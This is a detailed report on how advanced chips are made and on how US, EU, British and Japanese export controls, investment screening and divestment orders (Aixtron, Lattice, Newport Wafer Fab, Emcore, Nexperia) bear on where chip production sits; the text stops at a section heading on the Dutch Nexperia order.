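# How Investment Screening and Allied Export Controls Are Changing Where Advanced Chips Are Designed, Made and Assembled

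## How advanced chips are made and what governments can restrict

The term "advanced chips" usually means chips made with the newest manufacturing processes, plus the fast memory that works beside them, though each law defines the term differently. These chips run AI data centres and recent phones, and few companies can make them. American firms design most of the processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the great majority, South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

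The United States and several allies want to limit the chips and know-how China can acquire, and they worry about how much of the world's supply comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Since about 2018 they have tightened export controls, examined foreign purchases of chip companies more closely and restricted some of their own investors. They have also begun subsidizing factories at home. The effect of each measure depends a good deal on how chips are made, so this section follows one chip through production.

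NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, sells the B200 processor for data centres. Epoch AI estimated in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* that NVIDIA keeps a gross margin of about 80 percent on the chip, which would put its price near $32,000. So NVIDIA keeps most of the money, and the companies further down the supply chain share the remaining $6,400 or so.

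### Design

NVIDIA's engineers describe what the chip should do, and software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and the wiring between them. The same software checks that the circuit will work and that a factory can build it. Most of this software comes from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Mentor Graphics, an American business owned by Germany's Siemens. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a survey of the industry on the website of Taiwan's overseas missions, puts their combined share at about 70 percent, but the figure comes from a 2022 article and may have changed since. Designers also license finished blocks, such as a processor core or a memory interface, instead of designing everything themselves.

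Every chip depends on design tools and circuit blocks, but the business of selling them is small. ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports revenue of $5.75 billion for the first quarter of 2026, including design services. TSMC alone took in about six times as much in the same quarter.

NVIDIA is a "fabless" company, meaning it owns no chip factories. American companies held roughly 69 percent of the world's chip-design revenue in 2024, Taiwanese companies 17 percent and Chinese companies 12 percent, according to *Taiwan at the Core*. Those shares are based on where companies have their headquarters, and their engineers may well work elsewhere. NVIDIA reported about 42,000 employees in 38 countries, 31,000 of them in research and development, in the annual report it filed in February 2026.

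### Fabrication

The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips other firms have designed, which for the B200 is TSMC. The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and builds the circuit on it in layers. Machines deposit a film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and etching removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. Other machines fire atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. The foundry repeats this cycle many times, adds layers of copper wiring, polishes each one flat, and finally tests the wafer to find which of its chips, called dies at this stage, work. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip's processor dies come out of this stage roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships.

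The industry groups manufacturing processes into generations called nodes, which it labels in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. TSMC makes the B200 on a process from its 4-nanometre family. The newest chips on sale in 2026 are made on 2-nanometre processes.

Lithography limits how small the pattern can be. The older method uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Its most capable form, immersion DUV, puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The newer method uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose wavelength is more than ten times shorter. A chipmaker without EUV can still make fairly small features by exposing the same layer several times with immersion DUV, but each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors that reduce the number of working chips per wafer. Governments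 therefore care a great deal about sales of EUV machines, and nearly as much about sales of immersion DUV machines.

Only ASML makes EUV machines. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists it as the world's largest toolmaker, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market. American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are strongest in deposition, etching and inspection, where they compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron. Among the ten largest toolmakers in the third quarter of 2025, American firms took 43.7 percent of revenue, Dutch firms 27.7 percent, Japanese firms 24.1 percent and China's Naura 4.4 percent. The supply of materials is, if anything, more concentrated. According to *Taiwan at the Core*, four Japanese companies hold about three-quarters of the market for high-end photoresist and a near-monopoly in the kind that EUV needs.

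TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5 percent, Samsung's at 5.9 percent and that of SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, at 5.4 percent. These figures combine old and new nodes and leave out companies that make their own chips, most notably Intel. For the 3- to 5-nanometre nodes that AI processors use, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90 percent.

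TSMC has rivals at the newest node. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But having a product on the market does not mean a company can take over another's orders. In the following quarter, when TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines were full, its revenue grew 12.1 percent and Samsung's foundry revenue grew 1.8 percent.

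### Memory

A processor of this kind spends much of its time waiting for data, so NVIDIA places stacks of ordinary working-memory chips, known as DRAM, right beside it. These stacks are called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the B200 carries 192 gigabytes of it. At about $2,900, HBM is the most expensive part of the chip, while the processor die accounts for less than 15 percent of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025.

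Three companies make nearly all HBM. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives second-quarter revenue shares of 50 percent for SK hynix and 33 percent for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18 percent for the American firm Micron. The shares add up to 101 percent, presumably because of rounding. The same three firms lead in ordinary DRAM, but China's CXMT also competes there. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) puts CXMT's share of DRAM revenue at 9 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

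### Packaging and test

The final stage is assembly, test and packaging, which means cutting up the wafer, joining the pieces, enclosing them and checking that the result works. For most chips this work is fairly labour-intensive, so companies have long sent it to lower-wage parts of Asia. Specialist contractors do much of it, and the two largest are Taiwan's ASE and the American firm Amkor. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, estimates that companies based in Taiwan and China together hold more than 70 percent of the market.

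The B200 needs a harder process called advanced packaging, which mounts the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a layer of very fine wiring so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC's version, CoWoS, adds about $1,100 to the cost of a B200. It has been in short supply since 2023, even though, on Epoch AI's figures, TSMC raised its capacity about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The same analysis found that the four big AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. Packaging and memory were the scarce inputs that year. A country that built only a 4-nanometre factory would have had to send its wafers abroad to be made into AI chips.

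Companies' market shares show who controls each step, but the plants may be in another country. A Boston Consulting Group report of May 2024, reproduced in *Taiwan at the Core*, estimated how the value added at each step was divided among countries in 2022. The upper rows of the table assign value by company headquarters, and the fabrication and assembly rows assign it by factory location.

| Activity | US | EU | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | China |
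|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software and licensed blocks | 68% | 25% | <1% | <1% | 3% | <1% |
| Design of logic chips (processors) | 65% | 9% | 4% | 3% | 11% | 5% |
| Design of memory chips | 25% | <1% | 7% | 60% | 4% | 3% |
| Manufacturing equipment | 47% | 18% | 25% | 3% | <1% | 3% |
| Materials | 9% | 6% | 12% | 18% | 28% | 18% |
| Wafer fabrication | 10% | 8% | 17% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
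| Assembly, test and packaging | 3% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 28% | 30% |

China's 24 percent share of fabrication includes chips of every generation, so it is a poor guide to the country's share of advanced ones. According to the same report, South Korean and Taiwanese companies lead in chips below 10 nanometres. The United States earns the most from chips but had only about a tenth of the fabrication and very little of the assembly.

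### Why the leaders are hard to replace

A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, most of which goes on machines. A wafer passes through hundreds of steps and each kind of machine does only a few of them, so the factory needs many kinds of machine, and many copies of each to keep the wafers moving. A single EUV machine costs well over $100 million. Chipmakers worldwide spent $40.53 billion on equipment in the second quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than a year before, according to the industry association SEMI (2026).

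A factory at the frontier cannot simply switch to the next node, because smaller features need finer lithography and newer designs that build upwards need more rounds of deposition and etching. The owner can move some machines to the new line but has to buy the critical ones new, and the old line goes on making older chips. A government that pays for a leading factory is therefore paying for one generation, and in a few years it will have to decide whether to pay for the next.

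Only a company with very large sales can sustain this spending. TSMC invested $40.9 billion in 2025, about a third of its revenue. SMIC invested $7.3 billion and GlobalFoundries, the largest American foundry, $0.7 billion. GlobalFoundries' revenue that year was $6.8 billion, so one leading factory would cost several years of its sales.

The other part is experience. A new process produces many faulty chips at first, and engineers reduce the number by running wafers through it and finding out what went wrong. The company with the most orders learns fastest, and customers prefer the company with the fewest faults. A rival needs customers who will accept worse results for a while, at a time when everybody is short of chips.

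### What a government can act on

Governments have three things to work with.

Governments can use inbound screening to block foreign companies from buying domestic chipmakers, or to attach conditions to the purchases. They can use outbound screening to limit what their own investors put into chip companies abroad.

Governments can restrict both the sale and the servicing of goods, usually by requiring an export licence, which is government permission for a particular sale. The government can grant the licence, refuse it or add terms, and the seller may not ship without it. The United States applies some of these rules even to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Restrictions on servicing matter because a chipmaking machine needs parts, software and visiting engineers for as long as it runs, so a ban on service also affects machines the customer already owns.

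Governments can also lower the cost of building a factory with subsidies, which are grants, cheap loans or tax credits funded with public money. They offer these because the same factory costs more in some countries than in others. They can impose tariffs, which are taxes that importers pay on foreign goods, to make those goods more expensive in the hope that somebody will produce them at home.

NVIDIA's dealings with China show how licences and tariffs work in practice. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip whose performance was low enough to meet the earlier limits. NVIDIA wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. In August the government granted licences for some customers, which led to about $60 million in sales. In February 2026 it licensed small quantities of a stronger chip, the H200, on condition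 that each one pass through the United States for inspection. Each chip therefore counts as a US import and incurs a 25 percent tariff, even though its buyer is in China. When NVIDIA filed its report, it had not sold any H200s on these terms and did not know whether China would let them in.

None of these restrictions caused a factory to move, but they do determine who gets the output. When TSMC does not use a wafer for a Chinese order, it uses it for the next customer in the queue, in the same building. Such restrictions can also push the restricted country to build for itself. TechInsights found that Chinese toolmakers gained business as foreign suppliers pulled back under the export rules. China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment in the first quarter of 2026, at $10.99 billion compared with $3.28 billion for North America.

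The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, divides American policy along similar lines, into a "protect" track of export controls and investment limits and a "promote" track that builds supply chains with partners. The two overlap, because a company that fears losing access to machines or customers may build its next plant somewhere safer, so a restriction can help to move capacity. But the company still has to decide to build, and to find money, machines, engineers and buyers in the new place. AI demand is strong enough that companies would be building a great deal anyway. It is harder to tell how much of the new capacity outside Taiwan and China is due to restrictions, how much to government funding, and how much would have been built regardless than to tell whether the controls work.

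## How governments review foreign purchases of chip companies

Governments screen inbound investment because a company that wants another country's chip technology can try to buy a firm that has it, along with the firm's patents and engineers. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, does the screening. Its annual report for 2025, published in August 2026, describes the procedure and gives figures for each stage.

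### How a deal goes through CFIUS

CFIUS may review only "covered transactions", which the policy-news site Legis1 sorts into three groups: takeovers that could give a foreigner control of a US business, smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and certain purchases of land near military sites, ports or airports. The regulations set no ownership percentage at which control begins. They define critical technologies mainly by pointing to the export-control lists, so a company whose products the government already restricts for export will usually count as a critical-technology business.

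Most filings are voluntary. A filing is compulsory for some investments in companies that make or develop critical technology, broadly where exporting that technology to the buyer would need a licence. It is also compulsory for some deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer. Other buyers file because clearance brings a "safe harbor", meaning CFIUS will not reopen the deal unless it finds, for example, that the parties misstated something important or broke their conditions. CFIUS can also review a deal that nobody has filed, even after it has closed. In 2025 it looked into 90 such deals, opened official inquiries into 62 of them and asked for a filing in nine.

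The parties choose between a short declaration and a full notice. They usually send a draft notice first, and in 2025 CFIUS took about five working days on average to comment on a draft. The legal time limits begin only when CFIUS accepts the final notice.

| Stage | Time limit | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | 140 filed; CFIUS cleared 92, asked for a full notice in 36 and reached no conclusion in 11; the parties withdrew one |
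| Review of a full notice | 45 days | 207 notices |
| Investigation | 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary cases | 114 notices, 8 of them with an extension |
| President's decision | 15 days | 2 decisions |

On paper, a full notice takes at most 120 days, but it can take much longer because the parties may ask to withdraw the notice and refile it, which restarts the clock. They do this mostly after CFIUS has told them that the deal poses a risk and they want more time to consider its terms. In 2025, parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them.

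The government can attach conditions to a deal, known as mitigation, instead of blocking it. CFIUS can limit which technical information the foreign owner sees, require a government-approved security officer, or make the company promise to keep supplying the US government. It can also require that certain facilities and operations stay in the United States. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 such agreements and conditions.

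If CFIUS thinks no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the president, who alone can prohibit it. Few deals get that far. Companies filed 2,263 notices between 2016 and 2025, and presidents issued nine decisions. Most buyers give up once they learn what CFIUS will recommend.

### Four chip deals

US presidents blocked three chip deals in three years, beginning with the sale of Aixtron, a German company whose machines deposit very thin films of material on wafers. BloombergQuint's *Obama Impedes Chinese Takeover of Aixtron on Security Risk* (2016) reported that its technology has possible military uses in satellite communications and radar. Germany cleared the sale to a Chinese-owned buyer on 8 September 2016, according to Covington's *President Obama Blocks Chinese Acquisition of Aixtron SE* (2016), and then withdrew its clearance. Aixtron had 713 employees at the time, 136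 of them in the United States (Semiconductor Today, 2016).

CFIUS could review the offer for Aixtron, a German company, because Aixtron had a subsidiary in California. In December 2016 President Obama prohibited the purchase of that subsidiary and of any asset its business used, including American patents (Federal Register, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of a Controlling Interest in Aixtron SE*, 2016). Aixtron pointed out that the order did not stop anyone from buying shares in the German parent. But the offer depended on American clearance, and it lapsed within days. The US government therefore had an effective veto over the sale of the whole company, although the American business employed only about a fifth of its staff.

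In 2016 Lattice Semiconductor, an American designer of programmable chips, agreed to sell itself for $1.3 billion to Canyon Bridge, a California private-equity firm with money from the Chinese state. The companies filed with CFIUS three times, hoping to find terms it would accept. President Trump blocked the sale in September 2017, citing among other things the Chinese government's role in the deal and the US government's own use of Lattice's chips.

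Broadcom was barely foreign when it bid about $117 billion for Qualcomm, the American designer of phone chips. Its legal seat was in Singapore, but it ran much of its business from California. When Qualcomm's board refused the offer, Broadcom asked the shareholders to elect new directors. CFIUS stepped in before there was an agreed deal to review. It worried that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending and that China's Huawei would then take the lead in 5G, the mobile network standard. President Trump blocked the bid in March 2018. Broadcom was already moving its legal seat to the United States and completed the move a few weeks later, which would probably have put it outside CFIUS's reach.

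Magnachip had the weakest ties to the United States of the four. It made chips that drive phone and television screens, and its factories and nearly all its staff were in South Korea, but it was a Delaware corporation listed on the New York Stock Exchange. In March 2021 it agreed to a $1.4 billion sale to Wise Road Capital, a Chinese private-equity firm, and did not file with CFIUS. CFIUS asked the parties to file a notice, ordered them not to close the sale in the meantime, and later told them it had found risks to national security. They abandoned the sale in December 2021 without a presidential order.

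CFIUS can review the sale of many chip companies based outside the United States because they have an American subsidiary, American patents or an American listing. But a company that expects to be sold to a Chinese buyer one day has a reason to limit those links, and CFIUS cannot review the sale of a company that has none.

### What CFIUS did in 2025

CFIUS handled 347 transactions in 2025, up from 325 in 2024. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, calls this the first rise since 2022 and notes that declarations account for all of it. Kirkland & Ellis (2026), another law firm, describes the same filings as generally flat over three years. Full notices, which take up most of the committee's time, numbered 233 in 2023, 209 in 2024 and 207 in 2025.

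CFIUS counted 17 notices in 2025 for American companies in "semiconductor and other electronic component manufacturing", compared with 4 in 2024 and 16 in 2023. These figures are only a rough measure of chip deals. The category includes makers of ordinary electronic components, while American industry codes put chipmaking machines under industrial machinery, which had only three notices, and chip-design software under software publishing. A deal that the parties withdraw and refile also counts each time, so with numbers this small, a few such deals could explain much of the jump from 2024. The category had four short declarations in each of the three years.

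Refiling also distorts the count by country. Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, followed by investors from Japan with 23, the United Arab Emirates with 18 and Canada with 15. When CFIUS counts each deal once, Japan, the Emirates and Canada rank highest. Chinese buyers presumably refile more often because their deals are harder to clear.

Allied buyers account for an even larger share of filings involving critical technology companies. The committee handled 166 such filings in 2025. Japanese buyers took part in 20, French buyers in 16, Israeli buyers in 15 and German buyers in 13, while Chinese buyers took part in eight.

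CFIUS cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements, about 7 percent of the total. According to Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, several measures of mitigation fell. The firm attributes this partly to gaps in government funding, but says the decline is also consistent with the administration's aim of speeding up investment. Timing may explain some of the decline. Parties withdrew 14 notices in 2025 and refiled them in 2026, so any agreements on those deals will appear in the next annual report.

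CFIUS did not become more lenient with the deals that worried it most. Buyers abandoned seven deals because CFIUS saw no way to fix the risk or because they would not accept its terms. In two more, a presidential order required the buyer to sell the American business, a power that matters most after a purchase has closed. Clifford Chance found that CFIUS effectively blocked more deals than before, and suggested that parties may have filed more sensitive deals.

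The Treasury launched the Known Investor pilot in 2025 under President Trump's America First Investment Policy, which called for a "fast track" for investors from allied and partner countries. The pilot collects detailed information about investors before they have a deal to file, so officials don't have to gather it all during each review. Mayer Brown (2026) expects formal rules to follow, with quicker reviews for investors who have good compliance records and come from favored countries. The pilot may shorten the review of the buyer, but CFIUS will still have to study the American company, which is often harder in a chip deal.

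### Europe's new rules

In the European Union, each member state screens investments under its own law. A 2019 EU regulation lets governments and the European Commission exchange information about purchases by non-EU buyers, but does not require every country to have a screening system. Its replacement, Regulation 2026/1386, became law in June 2026 and applies from 17 January 2028. According to the preamble to the European Union's *On the Screening of Foreign Investments in the Union* (2026), some investors had used countries without screening as a "gateway" to the rest of the Union.

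That gap had closed before the new rules were final. Barth, Kemp and Coleman, of the law firm Linklaters, point out that all 27 member states now screen, since Cyprus brought in its system in April 2026. They think the bigger change is that a buyer in certain sectors may not close a deal until the government approves it. Some countries used to let the buyer close first.

The compulsory list covers companies dealing in military goods, dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), quantum technology, some kinds of AI, strategic raw materials and voting systems. It also covers major financial institutions and critical companies in transport, energy and digital infrastructure. The European Union's text defines the chip category very broadly, including chip design, design software, fabrication, packaging, manufacturing equipment and its core components, and the materials that go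 into chips. It sets no threshold for how advanced the chip must be, so a European maker of simple power chips falls under the same rule as a maker of parts for lithography machines.

In the EU, the member state where the target company is located decides whether to allow the purchase. It has 45 days for a first review and can then open a longer investigation, for which the regulation sets no time limit. Other member states can comment, and the Commission can issue an opinion but cannot veto the purchase. The deciding government must consider the comments and opinion, hold a meeting if asked, and explain its reasons if it disagrees.

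The new rules also cover foreign buyers that already own a company inside the Union. A case about a Hungarian quarry had shown the problem. Hungary stopped Xella Magyarország, a maker of concrete products, from buying a company that dug gravel, sand and clay. Xella had a German parent, with a Luxembourg company above that and a Bermudan company further up. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the 2019 regulation did not apply, because it covered only investments by companies from outside the Union and Xella was Hungarian. The court also held that Hungary had breached Xella's freedom of establishment, the right of EU companies to set up and buy businesses in other member states. A government may restrict that freedom only to meet a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and the court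 found that protecting a regional supply of gravel did not meet that test.

The company that bid for Aixtron was German, Grand Chip Investment GmbH, but its Luxembourg parent was controlled by a Chinese fund. If the same chain of companies had bid for a German maker of chip equipment in 2025, when the 2019 regulation was still in force, the regulation would not have applied on its face because the buyer was German. The regulation had an exception for circumvention, as the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check Out My Gravel Pit* (2023) notes, and it might well have covered a company that existed only to make this one purchase.

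If the Chinese fund had bid through a genuine German engineering firm that it had owned for ten years, the bid would have been much harder to call circumvention, so Germany would have had no duty under EU law to tell the other member states or the Commission. Germany could still have tried to use its own law. Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation* says that several countries already treated such deals as within their national rules, but that the Xella judgment left them uncertain. Equipment with uses in military radar is a far better reason for a refusal than the gravel at issue in Xella, so Germany would probably have had a good case, though the buyer could have challenged the refusal in court.

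From January 2028 the regulation covers both versions of the deal. It applies to investments by foreign investors through a "subsidiary in the Union", an EU company that the investor controls directly or indirectly. The target makes chip equipment, so the buyer must file and wait. If the Chinese state controls the fund, Germany must notify the other governments and the Commission within 15 days of the filing. The other governments then have 20 days to comment and the Commission has 30 days to give an opinion, or longer if they ask for more information. If the fund is private, Germany must notify them only in certain cases, for instance when it opens an in-depth investigation and the target has a subsidiary in another member state.

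Germany may then approve the deal, with or without conditions, or prohibit it, but only if nothing else would deal with the risk. The freedom of establishment still protects the German engineering firm as a buyer, and the preamble to the new regulation repeats the court's test of a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. The regulation requires every government to review such deals and gives it a clearer legal basis for doing so, but a court may still overturn a refusal, and two governments may judge similar deals differently.

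### Britain and Japan

Britain's system dates from January 2022 and, unusually, applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. When it began, a buyer had to notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, among them advanced materials, computing hardware and AI. The government has 30 working days for a first review and can then take 30 more, plus another 45 if the risk justifies it. It can also review smaller stakes and purchases of assets such as patents, so a buyer cannot avoid review by buying only a company's technology.

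Japan reviews much smaller stakes. Since 2020 a foreign investor has generally had to notify the government before buying as little as 1 percent of a listed company in a sensitive sector, which includes chip manufacturing. The law sets a 30-day waiting period, which officials often shorten and can extend to five months. Applying the 1 percent threshold to everyone would overwhelm the ministries, so Japan exempts many investors who promise to stay out of management and away from sensitive technology. Officials still learn of nearly every stake but can concentrate on investors who want influence.

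### What screening does to location

Investment screening controls who owns a chip company, which only indirectly affects where its chips are designed and made. A buyer could move engineers, close a plant or copy a process to a factory at home, and a government can prevent this by blocking the sale. Lattice's designers continued to work for an American company after the United States blocked its sale. But Lattice had no factories of its own, and foundries in Asia made its chips before and after the decision.

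Blocking a sale does not keep the company healthy, and screening authorities have no money to offer it in place of the buyer's. After President Obama's order, Semiconductor Today reported that Aixtron needed to bring its costs into line with its income and might cut jobs. Magnachip decided in 2025 to leave the display-chip business that had helped make its sale sensitive.

Mitigation affects location more directly, because an agreement can require a company to keep certain operations, such as a plant or laboratory, in the United States while the agreement lasts. The EU regulation likewise allows conditions on continued business activity and on supply to particular customers. CFIUS does not publish the terms of individual agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 15 in 2025 concerned chip companies or kept a facility where it was. Such conditions can preserve existing operations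 but do not add capacity.

New factories largely escape review. CFIUS does not review greenfield investments, in which a foreign company builds a plant instead of buying a business, unless the land is near a sensitive site. TSMC did not have to acquire an American company to build in Arizona. The EU regulation covers greenfield investments but exempts them from compulsory approval, and the preamble in the version from the Council of the European Union (2026) lets each country decide whether to screen them.

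This is mostly deliberate, since the same governments are paying foreign chipmakers to come. The risk is that a company from a rival country could open a design office next to a leading chip firm and hire its engineers, in most places without needing approval from an investment authority. For this reason, the America First Investment Policy proposed stronger powers over greenfield projects, aimed at foreign adversaries. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed a separate law, the Industrial Accelerator Act, which A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* describes as the next stage of its foreign investment reforms.

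Most of the delay falls on buyers from friendly countries, because they file most of the deals. In 2025 the median case that closed in the first review took 45 days, and the median case that went to investigation took 91. Those figures exclude days when the government had no funding. CFIUS stopped its clock for more than 120 days during the lapses of late 2025 and early 2026, so a Japanese company buying an American chip-tool maker could have waited months longer than the statistics show. According to Kirkland & Ellis, almost a quarter of notices since 2022 have run past 90 days and had to be refiled. A wait that long can decide whether a small chip company short of cash sells to a foreign buyer at all.

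The deterrent effect of investment screening is hard to measure. CFIUS can count only the deals that parties file or its staff discover, and a buyer that never bids because its lawyers expect a refusal leaves no record. Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2023, 26 in 2024 and 33 in 2025, so they have not given up on American companies altogether. These counts include refilings, however, so it is impossible to tell how many separate deals they represent.

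A better test would compare purchases in sectors that a government has just begun to screen with purchases in similar sectors that it does not screen, before and after the change. Europe will make this comparison possible in 2028, when the ban on closing deals before approval takes effect across a fixed list of sectors. The difference may be small, because many member states have already screened chip deals for years and buyers will have had eighteen months to close deals before the rule applies.

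## How governments reverse purchases that have already closed

Screening is easiest before a deal closes, when the buyer has nothing to give back. But governments miss some deals and come to regret others, and by then the buyer may have copied the designs or merged the company into its own. Since 2022, Britain, the United States and the Netherlands have each stepped in after a Chinese-controlled buyer took over a chip business. The British and American cases each concerned one business in one country, while the Dutch case concerns Nexperia, which has plants in Europe and Asia. The Dutch case is still in the courts.

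### Powers over closed deals

A buyer that files with CFIUS and gets clearance has a safe harbor, but the US government can open a review of an unreported purchase at any time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, which it had owned for about five years. Jupiter is an American maker of video-display systems with military customers.

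Suirui did not sell Jupiter within the 120 days the order allowed, or by the later deadline CFIUS set. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued, the first time it had asked a court to enforce such an order under a 1988 law. The companies argued that CFIUS had not shown them enough of its evidence. The judge let them raise that defense but rejected it, and in May 2026 gave control of Jupiter to a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court, while the case continues. Courts cannot review the president's findings under this law, but the judge still had to weigh the danger before appointing a receiver, and found that Suirui's continued control posed imminent risks to national security.

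In Britain, the government can "call in" a deal for review up to five years after it closes, as long as it acts within six months of finding out. The law took effect in 2022 but covers deals back to 12 November 2020. If a buyer was required to notify the government and did not, the five-year limit does not apply and the purchase is legally void.

### Newport Wafer Fab and Emcore

Britain used this power on Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales, then the country's largest chip factory. Nexperia held 14 percent of it and bought the rest in July 2021, before the new law was in force. The government called in the deal for review in May 2022 and in November ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent, which would return its stake to 14 percent or less.

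The published order was based mainly on possible future risks rather than on what the factory was making. The government thought the site might return to compound semiconductors, which are chips made from materials such as gallium nitride and useful in radar and power electronics, and that this could undermine British capabilities. It also worried that the factory could give its owner access to the expertise of a cluster of compound-semiconductor companies in South Wales, or keep those companies out of future national security projects. Nexperia sold the plant to Vishay, an American chipmaker, for $177 million in a deal that closed in March 2024, and the factory stayed in Newport.

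The American case was much smaller. Emcore, an aerospace and defense supplier, sold its chip business and its indium phosphide wafer factory to HieFo in April 2024 for $2.92 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump blocks chips deal, cites security, China-related concerns*. Indium phosphide chips turn electrical signals into light and back for fibre-optic links. A Chinese citizen controlled HieFo, which made it a foreign buyer under CFIUS rules even though it was a Delaware company and one of its founders had been Emcore's vice president of engineering.

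HieFo filed with CFIUS only after the committee's staff had found the deal and investigated it. The U.S. Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* cites concerns that the owner could gain access to Emcore's designs and know-how and could send the chips to customers outside the United States.

On 2 January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the Emcore assets it had acquired. The White House order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, allowed 180 days. Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 July unless CFIUS granted more time. Until the sale, HieFo had to keep outsiders away from the technology and certify every week that it was complying. CFIUS had 30 days to object to any proposed buyer. After the sale, HieFo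 had to hand over or destroy every copy of the intellectual property, but its founders would still know the business they had learned at Emcore.

### Nexperia and its Chinese owner

Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and basic logic chips on old manufacturing processes. These chips switch currents and pass signals in cars, factory equipment and household electronics, and none comes close to any government's definition of an advanced chip.

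The company grew out of the chip division of Philips, the Dutch electronics group. Wingtech, which then mostly built phones for other brands, took control in 2019 and reached full ownership by 2020, paying a total of more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Netherlands had no general law for screening investments at the time. The law it introduced in 2023 covers only deals from September 2020 onward, so ministers could not use it to order a sale as Britain had done in Newport.

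Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and sent them for packaging and testing to its plants in Malaysia, the Philippines and Dongguan, in southern China. The head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026) that about 70 percent of shipments had come from Dongguan. So the European factories depended on the Dongguan plant to finish most of their chips, and that plant depended on European wafers.

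### The American affiliates rule

The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American goods. The listing did not apply to its subsidiary Nexperia, because the rules at the time exempted legally separate subsidiaries unless the government listed them by name.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, changed that test on 29 September 2025. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could get around the list by setting up new foreign companies, which its staff then had to find and add one by one. The new Affiliates Rule automatically applies the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so one listed company with 30 percent and another with 20 percent would trigger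 the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. A listed company could hold 49 percent and run the board without triggering it, though BIS treats such ties as a warning sign that exporters must look into.

Exporters have to work out who owns their customers, and they are liable for mistakes even if they acted in good faith. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, so Nexperia came under Wingtech's restrictions at once, though a temporary licence allowed some sales until 28 November.

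The rule was in force for only six weeks before the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimates that a year's suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications. That is a small number for such a broad rule, but it excludes sales that companies would have dropped instead of applying.

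In November 2026 BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS has neither withdrawn nor changed the rule, so it will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts. BIS gave no real reason for the extension, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the trade truce now runs to the same day. BIS wrote the rule to stop evasion, but in practice it has become something to bargain over with China, and a company like Nexperia cannot know more than a few weeks ahead whether it will apply.

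### The Dutch order and the Amsterdam court

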